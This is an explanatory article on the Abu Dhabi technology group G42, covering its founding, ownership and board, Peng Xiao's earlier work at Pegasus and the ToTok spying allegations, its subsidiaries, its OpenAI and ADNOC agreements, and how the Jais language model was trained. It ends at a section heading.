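# G42: founding, leadership under Peng Xiao and corporate structure

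## What is G42, how did it begin, and who owns and governs it?

G42 is a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It runs data centres, sells cloud computing and artificial intelligence to governments and companies, and owns businesses in health care, mapping, satellites and cybersecurity. Its legal parent is Group 42 Holding Ltd., a private company. The group dates from 2018 and had about 25,000 employees in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Its group chief executive is Peng Xiao, a former executive of the American software company MicroStrategy.

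G42 is not listed on a stock exchange, so it does not publish the accounts and shareholder lists that a listed company must. Public information about its ownership comes from company announcements, the accounts of a listed subsidiary, a US government rule and press reports. These sources are not equally reliable.

### Abu Dhabi and Sheikh Tahnoon

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruling family. Abu Dhabi, ruled by the Al Nahyan family, is the largest and holds most of the oil. Its rulers have held the federation's presidency since the emirates united in 1971. The current ruler and president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is Tahnoon's brother.

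Tahnoon, born in 1968, became national security adviser in February 2016 and one of Abu Dhabi's two deputy rulers in March 2023. In 2023 he also became chair of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund then worth about $790 billion. He chairs MGX, a state investment company for AI that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 with G42 and Mubadala, an older state investment company, as its two founding partners. He chaired MGX's third board meeting of the year in October 2026, according to *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026), a report in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. Outside the state funds, he chairs International Holding Company, a conglomerate listed on the Abu Dhabi exchange, and runs Royal Group, another conglomerate.

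Because of these posts, Tahnoon may hold office on both sides of a transaction when G42 sells to the Abu Dhabi government, raises money from a state fund or brings in a co-investor. Outsiders have great difficulty telling the state's interests from the family's, and G42's published documents do not distinguish the two.

### The founding in 2018

Published accounts differ on who founded the group. The Wire China, a news outlet that covers Chinese business, investigated G42 in late 2023 and named Tahnoon as the founder. Other public profiles name Xiao.

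G42's own documents do not settle who founded it. A history published for the company's fifth anniversary gives 2018 as the founding year and 30 people as the size of the first team, but names no founder. Xiao's biography on the company's website lists him as group chief executive and covers his career back to his years at MicroStrategy, also without calling him a founder. A press release from April 2021 comes closest to describing how Tahnoon and Xiao divided the work. In it, Silver Lake (2021), an American private equity firm that had just bought a stake in the group, credited Tahnoon with the leadership and Xiao with heading the management team.

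Both descriptions are probably partly right, in that Tahnoon supplied the backing and Xiao built the business. This is an inference, and the incorporation papers would be better evidence because they would show the first shareholders. The Wire China does not cite them for its attribution.

Little is on record about G42's first two years. In 2019, according to The Wire China, G42 invested in Guangzhou HeyGears, a Chinese 3D-printing firm, and Jollychic, a Chinese online retailer that sells to the Middle East. The group was also involved in ToTok, a messaging app that The New York Times linked to state surveillance in December 2019.

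### The pandemic and the purchases of 2020

G42 took on its first large public role during the Covid-19 pandemic. By the company's account, its health-care arm set up a testing laboratory, Biogenix Labs, in 14 days in early 2020. The same year, G42 announced a joint Covid detection laboratory with BGI Genomics, a Chinese gene-sequencing company. The partnership raised concerns among US officials about the privacy of genetic data after reports that G42 had helped distribute BGI's test kits in Nevada. The US government sanctioned three BGI units in March 2023. G42's anniversary history, published later that year, covers the testing work at some length but does not mention BGI.

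G42 and Sinopharm, a Chinese state-owned drug company, ran a Covid-19 vaccine trial in 2020 and then formed a joint venture to make the vaccine for the Middle East, with production in Abu Dhabi agreed in March 2021. G42 set up a company for this, Hayat Biotech, and says its product was the first Covid-19 vaccine made in the Arab world. G42 also worked with Abu Dhabi's Department of Health on diagnostics and the vaccine rollout, and on launching the Emirati Genome Program, which collects genomic data on the country's citizens. Nearly all of this information comes from company statements, none of which gives the value of the contracts. They do show that G42 was running public-health work for the state when it was barely two years old.

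In January 2020 G42 announced the purchase of Bayanat, a mapping and surveying business. A larger deal followed that November, when Mubadala transferred two companies to G42, Injazat (information technology services) and Khazna (data centres), and held a minority stake in G42 afterwards. Mubadala seems to have paid for its shares at least partly with these companies, though neither side has published the terms. At the time, Khazna had three data centres with a combined capacity of 40 megawatts, so the deal gave G42 physical computing infrastructure that a start-up would have needed years to build.

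In a similar transaction in 2023, G42 and Mubadala combined their health-care businesses into a company called M42. Health-care workers probably made up most of G42's workforce of more than 22,000, which the anniversary history describes as "AI experts, engineers, and visionaries". M42, which runs hospitals and clinics, has more than 20,000 employees by later counts.

### Who owns the shares

G42 lists four investors on its website: Mubadala, Silver Lake, Microsoft and the Dalio Family Office, which manages the wealth of the American hedge-fund founder Ray Dalio. It does not list Tahnoon or give the investors' percentage stakes.

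Press and reference accounts nevertheless describe Tahnoon as the controlling shareholder. A March 2023 article that Bumfrey (2023) reposted on a blog counted G42's companies as part of his "sprawling business empire". His control is plausible, given his position and the lack of any rival claimant, but the evidence for it is these accounts, whereas the company's own announcements confirm his chairmanship. No public document states how many shares he holds, whether he holds them in his own name or through another company, or whether his control comes from a majority of shares or special voting rights.

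For the outside investors, the sums are better known than the stakes:

- **Mubadala** took its minority stake in the 2020 exchange for Injazat and Khazna. The Wire China calls the investment "undisclosed".
- **Silver Lake** announced a "substantial investment" in April 2021 and said that the terms were private. Press reports put it at $800 million for a minority stake.
- **Microsoft** invested $1.5 billion in April 2024 and took a board seat, under conditions about Chinese equipment and American oversight, as TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* recounts.
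- **The Dalio Family Office** appears on G42's website without a date or an amount.

Outsiders cannot calculate ownership percentages from these sums because G42 has not published a valuation of the whole group at the time of any of the investments.

Ownership is much clearer one level down, at Presight, a data-analytics subsidiary that has been listed on the Abu Dhabi exchange since March 2023 and so has to disclose its owners. Presight lists Group 42 Holding with 68.4% of its shares, International Tech Group with 15%, an affiliate of the state oil company ADNOC with 4%, and professional and retail investors with the remaining 12.6%. Just before the listing, Presight's *Reports and consolidated financial statements* (2023) identified Group 42 Holding as its "parent company and controlling party", a private company registered in Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial free zone.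 Presight's *Reports and consolidated financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2025* uses the same wording. In both sets of accounts, the opening note names no owner above Group 42 Holding.

According to the article that Bumfrey reposted, Presight's share prospectus reported $347.9 million in sales to related parties in 2022, or 82.3% of the total, and listed the Abu Dhabi government as a related party. The percentage is consistent with Presight's audited revenue of $422.6 million that year. Under the international accounting standards that Presight follows, a government is normally a related party of a company when it controls the company or has significant influence over it. The listing therefore suggests that Presight's advisers saw the government as more than an ordinary customer, but it does not show whether the influence came through Mubadala's shares, Tahnoon or both.

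The same investors have also invested in G42's subsidiaries. When Bayanat sold shares to the public in October 2022, G42 (2022) named Silver Lake and International Holding Company as cornerstone investors, who commit to buy a block of shares before the general offer. Tahnoon chairs International Holding Company, a conglomerate, so one of his companies was buying shares in a subsidiary of another.

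### The board

The 2021 press release named five directors, and two more have joined since. G42's current leadership page lists a board title only for Martin Edelman, so the evidence that the seven still serve is more recent for some than for others.

- **Sheikh Tahnoon** is chairman. TNW still gave him that title in September 2026.
- **Peng Xiao** sits on the board as the group's chief executive. Abigael (2026), in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*, confirms that he was still running the group on 26 October 2026. The evidence for his board seat is older, from 2021.
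- **Khaldoon Al Mubarak** is managing director and group chief executive of Mubadala, and so comes from both a shareholder and the state. The 2021 release lists him.
- **Jassem Al Zaabi** was chairman of the Abu Dhabi Department of Finance, the emirate's treasury, when the same release named him. He represents no investor on G42's list.
- **Egon Durban**, co-chief executive of Silver Lake, joined as part of his firm's investment in 2021.
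- **Brad Smith**, Microsoft's president and vice chair, joined with Microsoft's investment in 2024.
- **Martin Edelman** is a partner in the American law firm Paul Hastings, with more than 30 years in mergers and acquisitions. He is also general counsel of G42's US arm, which makes him part of the company's management as well as a director. His seat is the best documented of the seven, since it appears on the company's website in late 2026.

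If these seven are the whole board, Silver Lake and Microsoft together have two votes, and Tahnoon, Xiao and the two Abu Dhabi officials have four. If those four voted together, they would have a majority without Edelman's vote.

G42's senior executives, like its board, have ties to the state. Mansoor Al Mansoori, who heads G42's international business, is a member of the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet. Bashar AlRosan, the chief legal and compliance officer, came from ADQ, a state holding company that Tahnoon chaired as of 2021, and was earlier general counsel of the Abu Dhabi Executive Office. Such ties are common in Abu Dhabi, where the pool of senior officials is small, and they are not evidence of misconduct, but they mean that an outside investor cannot count on much distance between G42's managers and the government.

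### What a board seat gives a minority investor

A board seat gives an investor a director who sees the accounts, the budget and large contracts before outsiders do, and who can question the chief executive and put objections on the record. For a company like Microsoft, which has its reputation and technology at stake in G42, early warning of problems may matter more than the vote.

Company law in Abu Dhabi Global Market follows the English model, in which shareholders with more than half of the votes can generally appoint and remove directors. When one shareholder has that majority, a director nominated by a minority investor can lose every vote and, in principle, the seat as well, unless a contract protects it. Directors also owe their duties to the company as a whole, so Durban and Smith may not simply act as agents for Silver Lake and Microsoft.

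Minority investors usually get most of their protection from the power to block decisions. Changes to a company's constitution normally need three quarters of the votes, so anyone with more than a quarter can block them. Without the percentages, it is impossible to say whether Mubadala, Silver Lake and Microsoft hold that much, alone or together. Investors of this size also tend to negotiate a shareholders' agreement that lists decisions needing their consent, such as issuing new shares, selling a major business or dealing with the controlling owner's other companies. Consent over dealings with the owner's other companies would be especially useful at G42, because Tahnoon chairs so many of them. No such agreement is public. Microsoft also has leverage through its contract with G42, which lets it audit the use of its technology, and because G42 has moved computing work onto Microsoft's cloud.

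Two American investors have seats on G42's board, but the US government evidently does not consider that influence enough to make G42 a US company. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department allowed two UAE companies to receive advanced AI chips without individual export licences. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) requires the two to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval. *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, by the law firm Steptoe, identifies them as Group 42 Holding and its subsidiary Core42.

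That same month, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. By September, the reported plans were larger. According to Century's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*, Bloomberg first reported exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars from outside investors and then, two days later, that G42 was considering selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW's summary of the Bloomberg report says another option was to establish a new company in the United States. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that G42 had made no final decision, and a G42 representative declined to comment on confidential discussions. TNW's summary doesn't specify whose shares the buyers would get. If Tahnoon does hold the controlling stake, a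 majority sale would require him either to sell shares or to let G42 issue enough new ones that he loses control.

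## Who is Peng Xiao, and what did he do at Pegasus?

Peng Xiao spent his early career in the United States, working on software that companies use to analyse their data. He moved to the UAE around the start of 2015 and ran Pegasus, a data-analytics company that sold to police and city authorities, before heading G42. Pegasus is unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name.

### From MicroStrategy to the UAE

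Xiao attended college and graduate school in the United States, according to The Wire China, and became a senior executive at MicroStrategy in Virginia. MicroStrategy was then best known for business intelligence software, which queries a company's databases and turns the results into reports and charts. Xiao was its chief technology officer and chief information officer. *Peng Xiao*, a profile on the website of Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, a hospital he chairs, credits him with leading research and development on business intelligence, secure identity and mobile commerce. He managed more than 1,000 engineers, according to a speaker biography at SALT, an investment conference.

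These profiles share whole phrases with the one on G42's website, so they probably all come from Xiao or G42. They list a decade in the software industry but not how much of it he spent at MicroStrategy.

At a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023, Xiao said he had come to the UAE "almost nine years ago" in answer to "a call to action from this nation" (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*). That fits The Wire China's date of 2015 for the start of his job at Pegasus. Xiao also confirmed that he had given up his US citizenship to become a UAE national. The New York Times had reported this two days earlier, along with the existence of a classified CIA report on him. Xiao said he had not finished reading the article. The existence of the CIA report shows that American intelligence was interested in Xiao, but not what it concluded.

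Peng Xiao's official biographies omit his years at Pegasus. G42's leadership page, *Invent a Better Everyday*, and the hospital's profile both go straight from MicroStrategy to G42. Most of the public evidence about his time at Pegasus therefore comes from press releases of the period and corporate records that The Wire China examined.

### What Pegasus sold

Pegasus was a subsidiary of DarkMatter, a UAE cybersecurity company founded by Faisal Al Bannai. Its main product was a "Big Data Platform", which it advertised as "all-source", an intelligence term for combining every available kind of information. Such systems typically combine records from different departments, match entries about the same person, vehicle or place, and show the connections to an analyst. Police can use them to investigate crimes, decide where to send patrols, or watch people who aren't suspected of a crime, depending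 on which records the systems hold and who may search them.

In December 2016, DarkMatter announced a memorandum of understanding between Pegasus and Dubai Police (DarkMatter, 2016). Pegasus would provide the platform and build tools on top of it "to help solve and prevent crime". The work had begun in Dubai Future Accelerators, a 12-week government programme that paired technology companies with public agencies. The programme's organisers valued the commercial agreements they had signed with 19 companies at $33.5 million in total, but DarkMatter did not give a price for its own agreement or specify which records the police would load into the system. A memorandum of understanding usually records an intention without obliging anyone to buy, so the announcement is better evidence of what Pegasus offered than of what Dubai Police went on to use.

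Four months later, on 29 April 2017, Pegasus (2017) announced a similar memorandum with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The two signed it in Dubai at Huawei's conference on "safe cities", the industry's term for city-wide systems of cameras, sensors and police databases. Huawei would contribute its Public Safety Cloud, a set of computing services for police forces, and its software for storing and processing large data sets, while Pegasus would provide the analysis. Xiao called the agreement "a significant step forward" in the company's plans to sell alongside larger partners. The agreement shows that he was working with Huawei on police technology before G42 existed. It predated the US sanctions on Huawei, which Gordon dates to 2020, so it broke no American restriction of that kind when Xiao made it.

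The Wire China, using records from the data platform WireScreen, found that Pegasus opened a Chinese company, Pegasus Technology Beijing, in 2015 and that Xiao was its executive director. The Wire China could not establish what the company did. In January 2024 a US congressman alleged that Xiao was affiliated with a network of companies supporting China's military. G42 denied this, The National (2024) reported.

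### DarkMatter's surveillance work

Outside the UAE, DarkMatter is best known for surveillance, not for the Pegasus platform. According to a Reuters investigation summarised by The Wire China, the company hired former American intelligence officials to develop a surveillance system that was later used to spy on opponents of the Emirati government. The summary does not date the spying or name the targets.

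The Wire China also does not say that Xiao took part in the surveillance, which it mentions to describe Pegasus's parent company. It describes his job as running Pegasus. The press releases from 2016 and 2017 do not show how much Xiao, as chief executive of one subsidiary, knew about the rest of the group's work. They do show that DarkMatter and Pegasus presented themselves as one business. DarkMatter issued the Dubai Police announcement, in which Al Bannai called the agreement an endorsement of "DarkMatter's technical capabilities".

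The evidence for a link between Pegasus and G42 is stronger, because people moved from one to the other. Besides Xiao, The Wire China identified two of them:

- **Zhou Xiaodong**, chief technology officer of G42's subsidiary Presight in 2023, had worked at both MicroStrategy and Pegasus.
- **Li Xiaoxu** was general manager of Beijing Qingzi Future Network Technology, a G42 subsidiary in China, and also held the post of supervisor at Pegasus Technology Beijing.

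Zhou's work at Presight also resembled what Pegasus had sold. In a video from a 2023 police conference, he called law enforcement "our main pillar". The shared staff and similar product suggest that part of G42 grew out of Pegasus. They are not evidence that G42 took over DarkMatter's surveillance of government opponents, which was a different activity and, as far as The Wire China reports, involved different people. In 2023, G42 answered questions from The Wire China with a general statement about its partnerships and AI governance work. The published reply does not mention Pegasus or DarkMatter.

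### ToTok

The spying allegation most closely linked to Xiao concerns ToTok, a free messaging, voice and video calling app that millions of people downloaded in 2019. The UAE had long banned internet calls on services such as Skype, and the Associated Press' *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok* attributes the app's rapid growth to its calls working there.

Much of the technology was Chinese. ToTok's co-founder, Giacomo Ziani, confirmed that he had bought code from YeeCall, the product of a Beijing company founded by two former Huawei executives.

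Google removed ToTok from its app store on 19 December 2019, and Apple removed it the next day, after The New York Times sent both companies questions. On 22 December, Mazzetti, Perlroth and Bergman (2019) reported in *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It's Secretly a Spy Tool* that the UAE government was using the app for surveillance. According to Fortune's (2019) summary of their report, officials could follow users' conversations, locations, relationships and shared media. Apple told Fortune that it was investigating, and Google replied that it acted on violations of its policies, but neither company confirmed the spying in those statements.

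A messaging app's operator can do what the report described without breaking into anyone's phone. People who install such an app commonly let it see their contacts and location, and the operator can also read their messages unless the app encrypts them so that only the sender and recipient can read them. The important question is therefore who controlled ToTok and its servers.

ToTok's publisher was Breej Holding, which The New York Times linked to DarkMatter. Press reports identified G42 as ToTok's sole registered shareholder. That shareholding is the firmest evidence against G42 in this case because it does not depend on anonymous officials, but it does not show who could read the data.

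Accounts of Xiao's role differ. The Wire China writes that he and G42 were "involved in the creation" of the app. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan 2026 report about the Trump family's dealings with the UAE, goes further, stating that Xiao "previously ran" it. The report's notes cite a November 2023 New York Times article for this part, so it probably adds no independent evidence, and The Wire China's narrower description is safer.

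ToTok denied the allegation. Its co-founder said in a Twitter video that the app had no link to any government, "Not the UAE, the US or China", The National reported. In January 2020 Ziani made a more limited claim to Associated Press, saying he had no knowledge that people and companies connected with the project had ties to the UAE's intelligence services. That statement could be true even if the report was right. The UAE authorities cited what they called strict privacy laws and did not address the report directly.

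Google let the app back into its store on 3 January 2020 and removed it again on 15 February. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Surveillance of individuals in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and globally* (2019), an entry in the American think tank's database of state cyber operations, lists ToTok as espionage and the UAE as the suspected sponsor. The entry dates from the same month as the newspaper's report and probably relies on it. The spying allegation rests on unpublished findings by American intelligence agencies. It deserves to be taken seriously because the Times's reporters had sources who knew those findings and the UAE's answer was weak, but outsiders cannot check it.

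### How Xiao runs G42

G42 says Xiao sets the group's business and product strategies and oversees its operating companies. The Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi profile refers to investment strategies instead of product strategies. Both descriptions fit a holding group in which the subsidiaries have their own executives and Xiao decides where the group puts its money and effort more than he manages any single business.

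He does not appear to have filled G42's top posts with former colleagues. His is the only biography on the group's leadership page that mentions Pegasus or MicroStrategy, though a few executives have no biography there. Ali Dalloul, the group's chief strategy officer and head of its US arm, came from Microsoft after three decades there. Mansoor Al Mansoori was the group's chief operating officer from 2020 to 2023, before taking up his present post. The known Pegasus veterans, Zhou and Li, worked one level down, in subsidiaries.

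Xiao also holds several posts outside G42:

- He is a board member of MBZUAI, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and was one of its founding trustees. The university was G42's partner on the Arabic language model Jais.
- He sits on Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which develops and carries out the emirate's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment.
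- He is chairman of Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi.

The council seat raises the clearest conflict of interest, because G42 sells AI infrastructure in Abu Dhabi and Xiao helps make the policy on it. Neither profile mentions rules on when he must recuse himself. According to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, he has also joined the board of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

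### What Xiao argues for in public

Xiao's most consistent theme is that AI is a utility. In February 2025, when G42 (2025) published its rules for handling dangerous capabilities in advanced models, he called AI "an essential utility" that would reshape economies as electricity had. In January 2026 he told Bloomberg Television that the UAE had been among the first countries to see AI as a national utility. *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO* (Reddy, 2026) covers the interview, in which he also described an "intelligence grid" that would carry AI to countries without enough of their own, with G42 as its "keystone". The comparison with electricity suits G42's business because a few very large plants produce computing and customers elsewhere pay for what they use.

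In the same interview he argued against a pause in AI development. He acknowledged worries about jobs, data centres' electricity needs and countries falling behind, but said that if the United States and its allies paused, others would carry on and take their markets and influence. This is a common argument in AI policy, and its weak point is the assumption that rivals would never agree to a joint pause. Xiao also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since G42 was then building one of the world's largest data centre campuses.

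On 26 October 2026, at the Dubai AI Festival, Xiao presented the UAE as a future exporter of intelligence instead of energy, as Abigael reported. By "intelligence" he meant AI services that run in the UAE for customers abroad. The campus is to use nuclear, solar and gas power, so the country would in effect be selling some of its energy in a different form. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) notes that this is Xiao's vision and that the government has set no official target for replacing energy exports with AI. In April 2026, the government announced a domestic goal of having AI agents at work in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years.

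Xiao also said in Dubai that the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes, which reported his remarks, gave no method for the number. In January he had linked nearly the same figure to low latency, meaning a short delay between a request and the reply, for users "from Singapore to Milan". Singapore is about 5,900 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, and a signal in optical fibre takes roughly 60 milliseconds to travel there and back. South Asia alone has about two billion people, so four billion within that radius is plausible, but the figure counts everyone who lives close enough and doesn't estimate how many would become customers. If four billion people did share the full five-gigawatt campus, each would have about 1.25 watts of its power, compared with the thousand or so watts that a single advanced AI chip draws.

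In January he expected the first 200 megawatts to be ready within a couple of months, then 200 to 500 megawatts each quarter. At that rate the remaining 4,800 megawatts would take about two and a half to six years. In late October EconoTimes still described the first 200 megawatts as due to begin operating in 2026, which suggests the opening had slipped.

Xiao has also publicly supported open models, which others can download and adapt. On 27 July 2026 G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of at least 38 companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia. The National (2026) quoted Xiao's post on X, in which he called the most capable open models "an essential part" of AI's future, "alongside frontier closed models". He avoided choosing between them, and G42, which sells computing power, can earn money from both. It is building a computing cluster for OpenAI, whose models are largely closed,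 and buys most of its advanced chips from Nvidia, which was campaigning for open models.

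## Which companies make up G42, and how was Jais built?

G42 does most of its work through companies that have their own executives and, in several cases, outside shareholders. In the table, a subsidiary is a company that G42 controls, usually by owning more than half of its shares. An affiliate has a looser tie to G42, such as a minority stake. The year after each name is when that person is known to have held the post, and some may have been replaced since.

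| Company | Business | How it joined | G42's stake | Head | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khazna | Data centres | Transfer from Mubadala, 2020 | Majority, exact size unpublished | Hassan Alnaqbi (2025) | Subsidiary |
| Core42 | Cloud computing, AI infrastructure | Merger of three G42 companies, 2023 | Unpublished | Kiril Evtimov (2023) | Subsidiary |
| Inception42 | AI agents, language models | Began as a research institute | Unpublished | Ashish Koshy (2026) | Subsidiary |
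| Presight | Data analytics | Founded within G42, 2020 | 68.4% | Thomas Pramotedham (2025) | Subsidiary |
| AIQ | AI for oil and gas | Joint venture with ADNOC, 2020 | 34.9%, through Presight | Magzhan Kenesbai, acting (2025) | Subsidiary |
| M42 | Hospitals, clinics, genomics | Merger with Mubadala's health business, 2023 | Unpublished | Dimitris Moulavasilis (2025) | Subsidiary |
| Space42 | Satellites, mapping | Merger of Bayanat and Yahsat, 2024 | About 42% | Karim Michel Sabbagh (2025) | Affiliate, by shareholding |
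| CPX | Cybersecurity | Purchase, 2024 | Unpublished | Hadi Anwar (2025) | Subsidiary |
| Analog | Edge computing (processing data near where devices collect it) | G42 investment, 2024 | Unpublished | Alex Kipman (2024) | Unclear |

Only Presight and Space42 are publicly listed, which is why many of the stakes are unpublished. Space42 is the hardest to classify because G42 presents it as the group's space business but doesn't own a majority of it. Under the merger terms, G42 held about 42% of the shares, making it the largest shareholder, and Mubadala held about 29%.

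G42 also has interests not listed in the table. In December 2022 it led a $500 million funding round for Astra Tech, a Dubai consumer technology company that later bought the calling app botim. The same year G42 set up 42XFund, which Gulf News' *ChatGPT creator OpenAI partners with Abu Dhabi's G42 in Middle East AI* describes as a multi-billion-dollar fund for technology companies in emerging markets.

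### Control and economic share: the case of AIQ

AIQ shows how a company can control a business while being entitled to only about a third of its profits. When ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, and G42 set AIQ up in October 2020, ADNOC took 60% and G42 40%. In May 2024 Presight acquired 51% and ADNOC kept 49%. G42 owns 68.4% of Presight, so its economic share of AIQ is:

0.684 × 0.51 = 0.349, or 34.9%

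If AIQ paid a dividend of 100 million dirhams and Presight passed on its full share, ADNOC would receive 49 million directly. Of Presight's 51 million, G42 would receive 34.9 million and other shareholders 16.1 million, including about 2 million for an ADNOC affiliate that owns 4% of Presight. ADNOC and its affiliate would together receive about 51 million, more than G42's 34.9 million.

G42's majority in Presight lets it choose Presight's board, and Presight's majority in AIQ normally lets it choose most of AIQ's. G42 therefore gained control of AIQ even though its share of the company fell from 40% to 34.9%. ADNOC still has influence beyond its stake because it is also a large customer. In 2025 AIQ announced a three-year, $340 million contract to install its ENERGYai system in ADNOC's oil and gas production business. ADNOC may also have negotiated a veto over some decisions, as minority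 owners often do.

### Khazna and the exit of e&

Mubadala transferred Khazna, a data-centre company, to G42 in 2020. In October 2021, G42 and e&, the telecoms company formerly called Etisalat, agreed to combine their data centres. They completed the deal in 2022, with e& holding 40% of the enlarged Khazna and G42 the rest, according to Mubasher's *e&, G42 complete transaction to combine data centres*. The enlarged company had 12 sites and a projected capacity of 300 megawatts. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, dates G42's acquisition of Khazna to 2022, probably conflating the 2020 transfer with the e& deal.

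In February 2025, e& told the Abu Dhabi exchange that it would sell its 40% stake in Khazna to G42 for 8 billion dirhams ($2.2 billion), according to the Gulf business news outlet AGBI (2025). That price implies a value of about $5.5 billion for Khazna as a whole. The capital gain was 5.1 billion dirhams ($1.4 billion) before a federal royalty and tax, so e& had carried the stake in its books at about 2.9 billion dirhams. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM mistakenly reported the $1.4 billion gain as the proceeds. About a month later, it reported that e& had completed the sale and would remain a major tenant.

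Khazna Data Centers then announced MGX and Silver Lake as minority shareholders, with G42 still holding the majority. None of the companies disclosed the size of the new stakes. If MGX and Silver Lake bought only from the 40% that e& had sold, G42 has at least 60%. If they also bought newly issued shares, G42 could have less, though still more than half. Silver Lake's web page *Khazna Data Centers* lists the company as a current investment dating from 2025.

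All of Khazna's known shareholders now have other ties to G42. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX, and Silver Lake owns part of G42. e& also had a tie to G42, since its chairman, Jassem Al Zaabi, was one of the G42 directors named in 2021. The $2.2 billion is therefore weaker evidence of Khazna's market value than a price agreed between unrelated parties would be.

### Core42 and Inception42

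In October 2023, at the GITEX technology fair in Dubai, G42 merged three of its companies into Core42: G42 Cloud, which supplied computing power; Injazat, which supplied information technology services; and Inception, the group's AI research company. G42 wanted a single supplier for large government and corporate projects. It made its chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, head of the new company and brought in the former heads of G42 Cloud and Inception as executives.

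The three stayed together for only about a year. In 2024 G42 made Inception a separate company again, leaving Core42 with cloud computing, infrastructure and services. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025) describes Core42 as a specialist in "sovereign cloud", meaning cloud computing that keeps data under one country's control and laws. Core42 is one of the two companies that the US export rule of July 2026 covers.

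Inception began as the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence and became Inception42 in June 2026. In Campaign Middle East's *G42's Inception rebrands to Inception42*, its head of marketing, Alan Griffin, attributed the new name to the company's move from research to installing AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for governments and large companies. Griffin said it was already working inside the country's biggest institutions but did not name them. InceptionClaw, an assistant launched in May 2026, went first to the company's own executives and then to other G42 companies, according to G42. Outside clients could apply for early access.

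### The agreements with OpenAI and ADNOC

G42 and OpenAI announced their first partnership in October 2023 without giving financial details. They later worked on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE, mainly for government use. According to MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI and G42 to develop UAE-specific version of ChatGPT*, it was to handle Arabic dialects and follow local content rules. G42 is also building Stargate UAE, a computing cluster for OpenAI and Oracle.

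On 2 November 2026, during a visit by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Abu Dhabi organisations signed four agreements with the company. G42 was a party to three of them:

- **The five-year agreement** is between Inception42 and OpenAI. They will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE and build products for large organisations there, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reported.
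- **The ADNOC agreement** is a separate contract lasting several years. Some reports name G42 as the third party, while Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) specifies Inception42.
- **The Mubadala agreement** commits Mubadala, Inception42 and OpenAI to using AI to find investments and assess their risks. Mubadala is thus a customer of the group as well as a shareholder.

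ADNOC will use OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage agents. The models will run on computers that G42 provides in the UAE and work with ADNOC's industrial data. They will first be used to plan how to develop oil and gas fields. ADNOC expects a complete plan to take hours instead of months, with human experts overseeing the major decisions. Later, agents are meant to analyse supply, demand, prices and profit margins before crude oil leaves the ground. Stanciuc notes in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (2026) that the companies did not disclose the contract's value or when the system will go into use, so the time saving is still a forecast.

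Some of this work seems to overlap with what AIQ already sells to ADNOC, but AIQ sells its own systems, whereas Inception42 supplies computing and advice around OpenAI's models. Three years earlier, Inception had been best known for building a model.

### Who built Jais, and on what machines

Jais is a large language model for Arabic and English, named after Jebel Jais, the UAE's highest mountain. Such a model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and can then write and answer questions. Inception, MBZUAI (Abu Dhabi's AI university) and the Californian chipmaker Cerebras developed Jais and released it in August 2023 for anyone to download.

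*Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes how Jais was built. Of the paper's 31 authors, 14 were at MBZUAI, 10 at Inception, including the lead authors, and 7 at Cerebras. Inception also ran its own collection of Arabic news, and Cerebras supplied the machines and engineers who knew how to use them. The paper does not specify the division of work any further.

The team trained Jais on Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer that Cerebras built in partnership with G42. Most AI chips are small pieces cut from a silicon wafer, but Cerebras makes one processor out of nearly a whole wafer and puts it in a machine called the CS-2. The final training runs used 16 CS-2s. A separate memory unit held the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and sent them layer by layer to every CS-2. Each machine worked on different text and returned its corrections, which the system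 added together before updating the parameters. This method avoided splitting the model across many chips, which engineers often have to do when they train large models on ordinary chips.

Beyond Jais, G42 and Cerebras agreed in July 2023 to build a series of supercomputers, nine in the original plan, the first at a reported cost of about $100 million. G42 had already bought 1% of Cerebras, its supplier, for $40 million through an affiliate in 2021, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). By 2025 it was also Cerebras's biggest customer. These ties delayed Cerebras's plans to sell shares to the public, amid scrutiny from American regulators. By December 2025 Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor, though G42 remained a customer. Neither company answered Semafor's questions about the change.

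### The shortage of Arabic text

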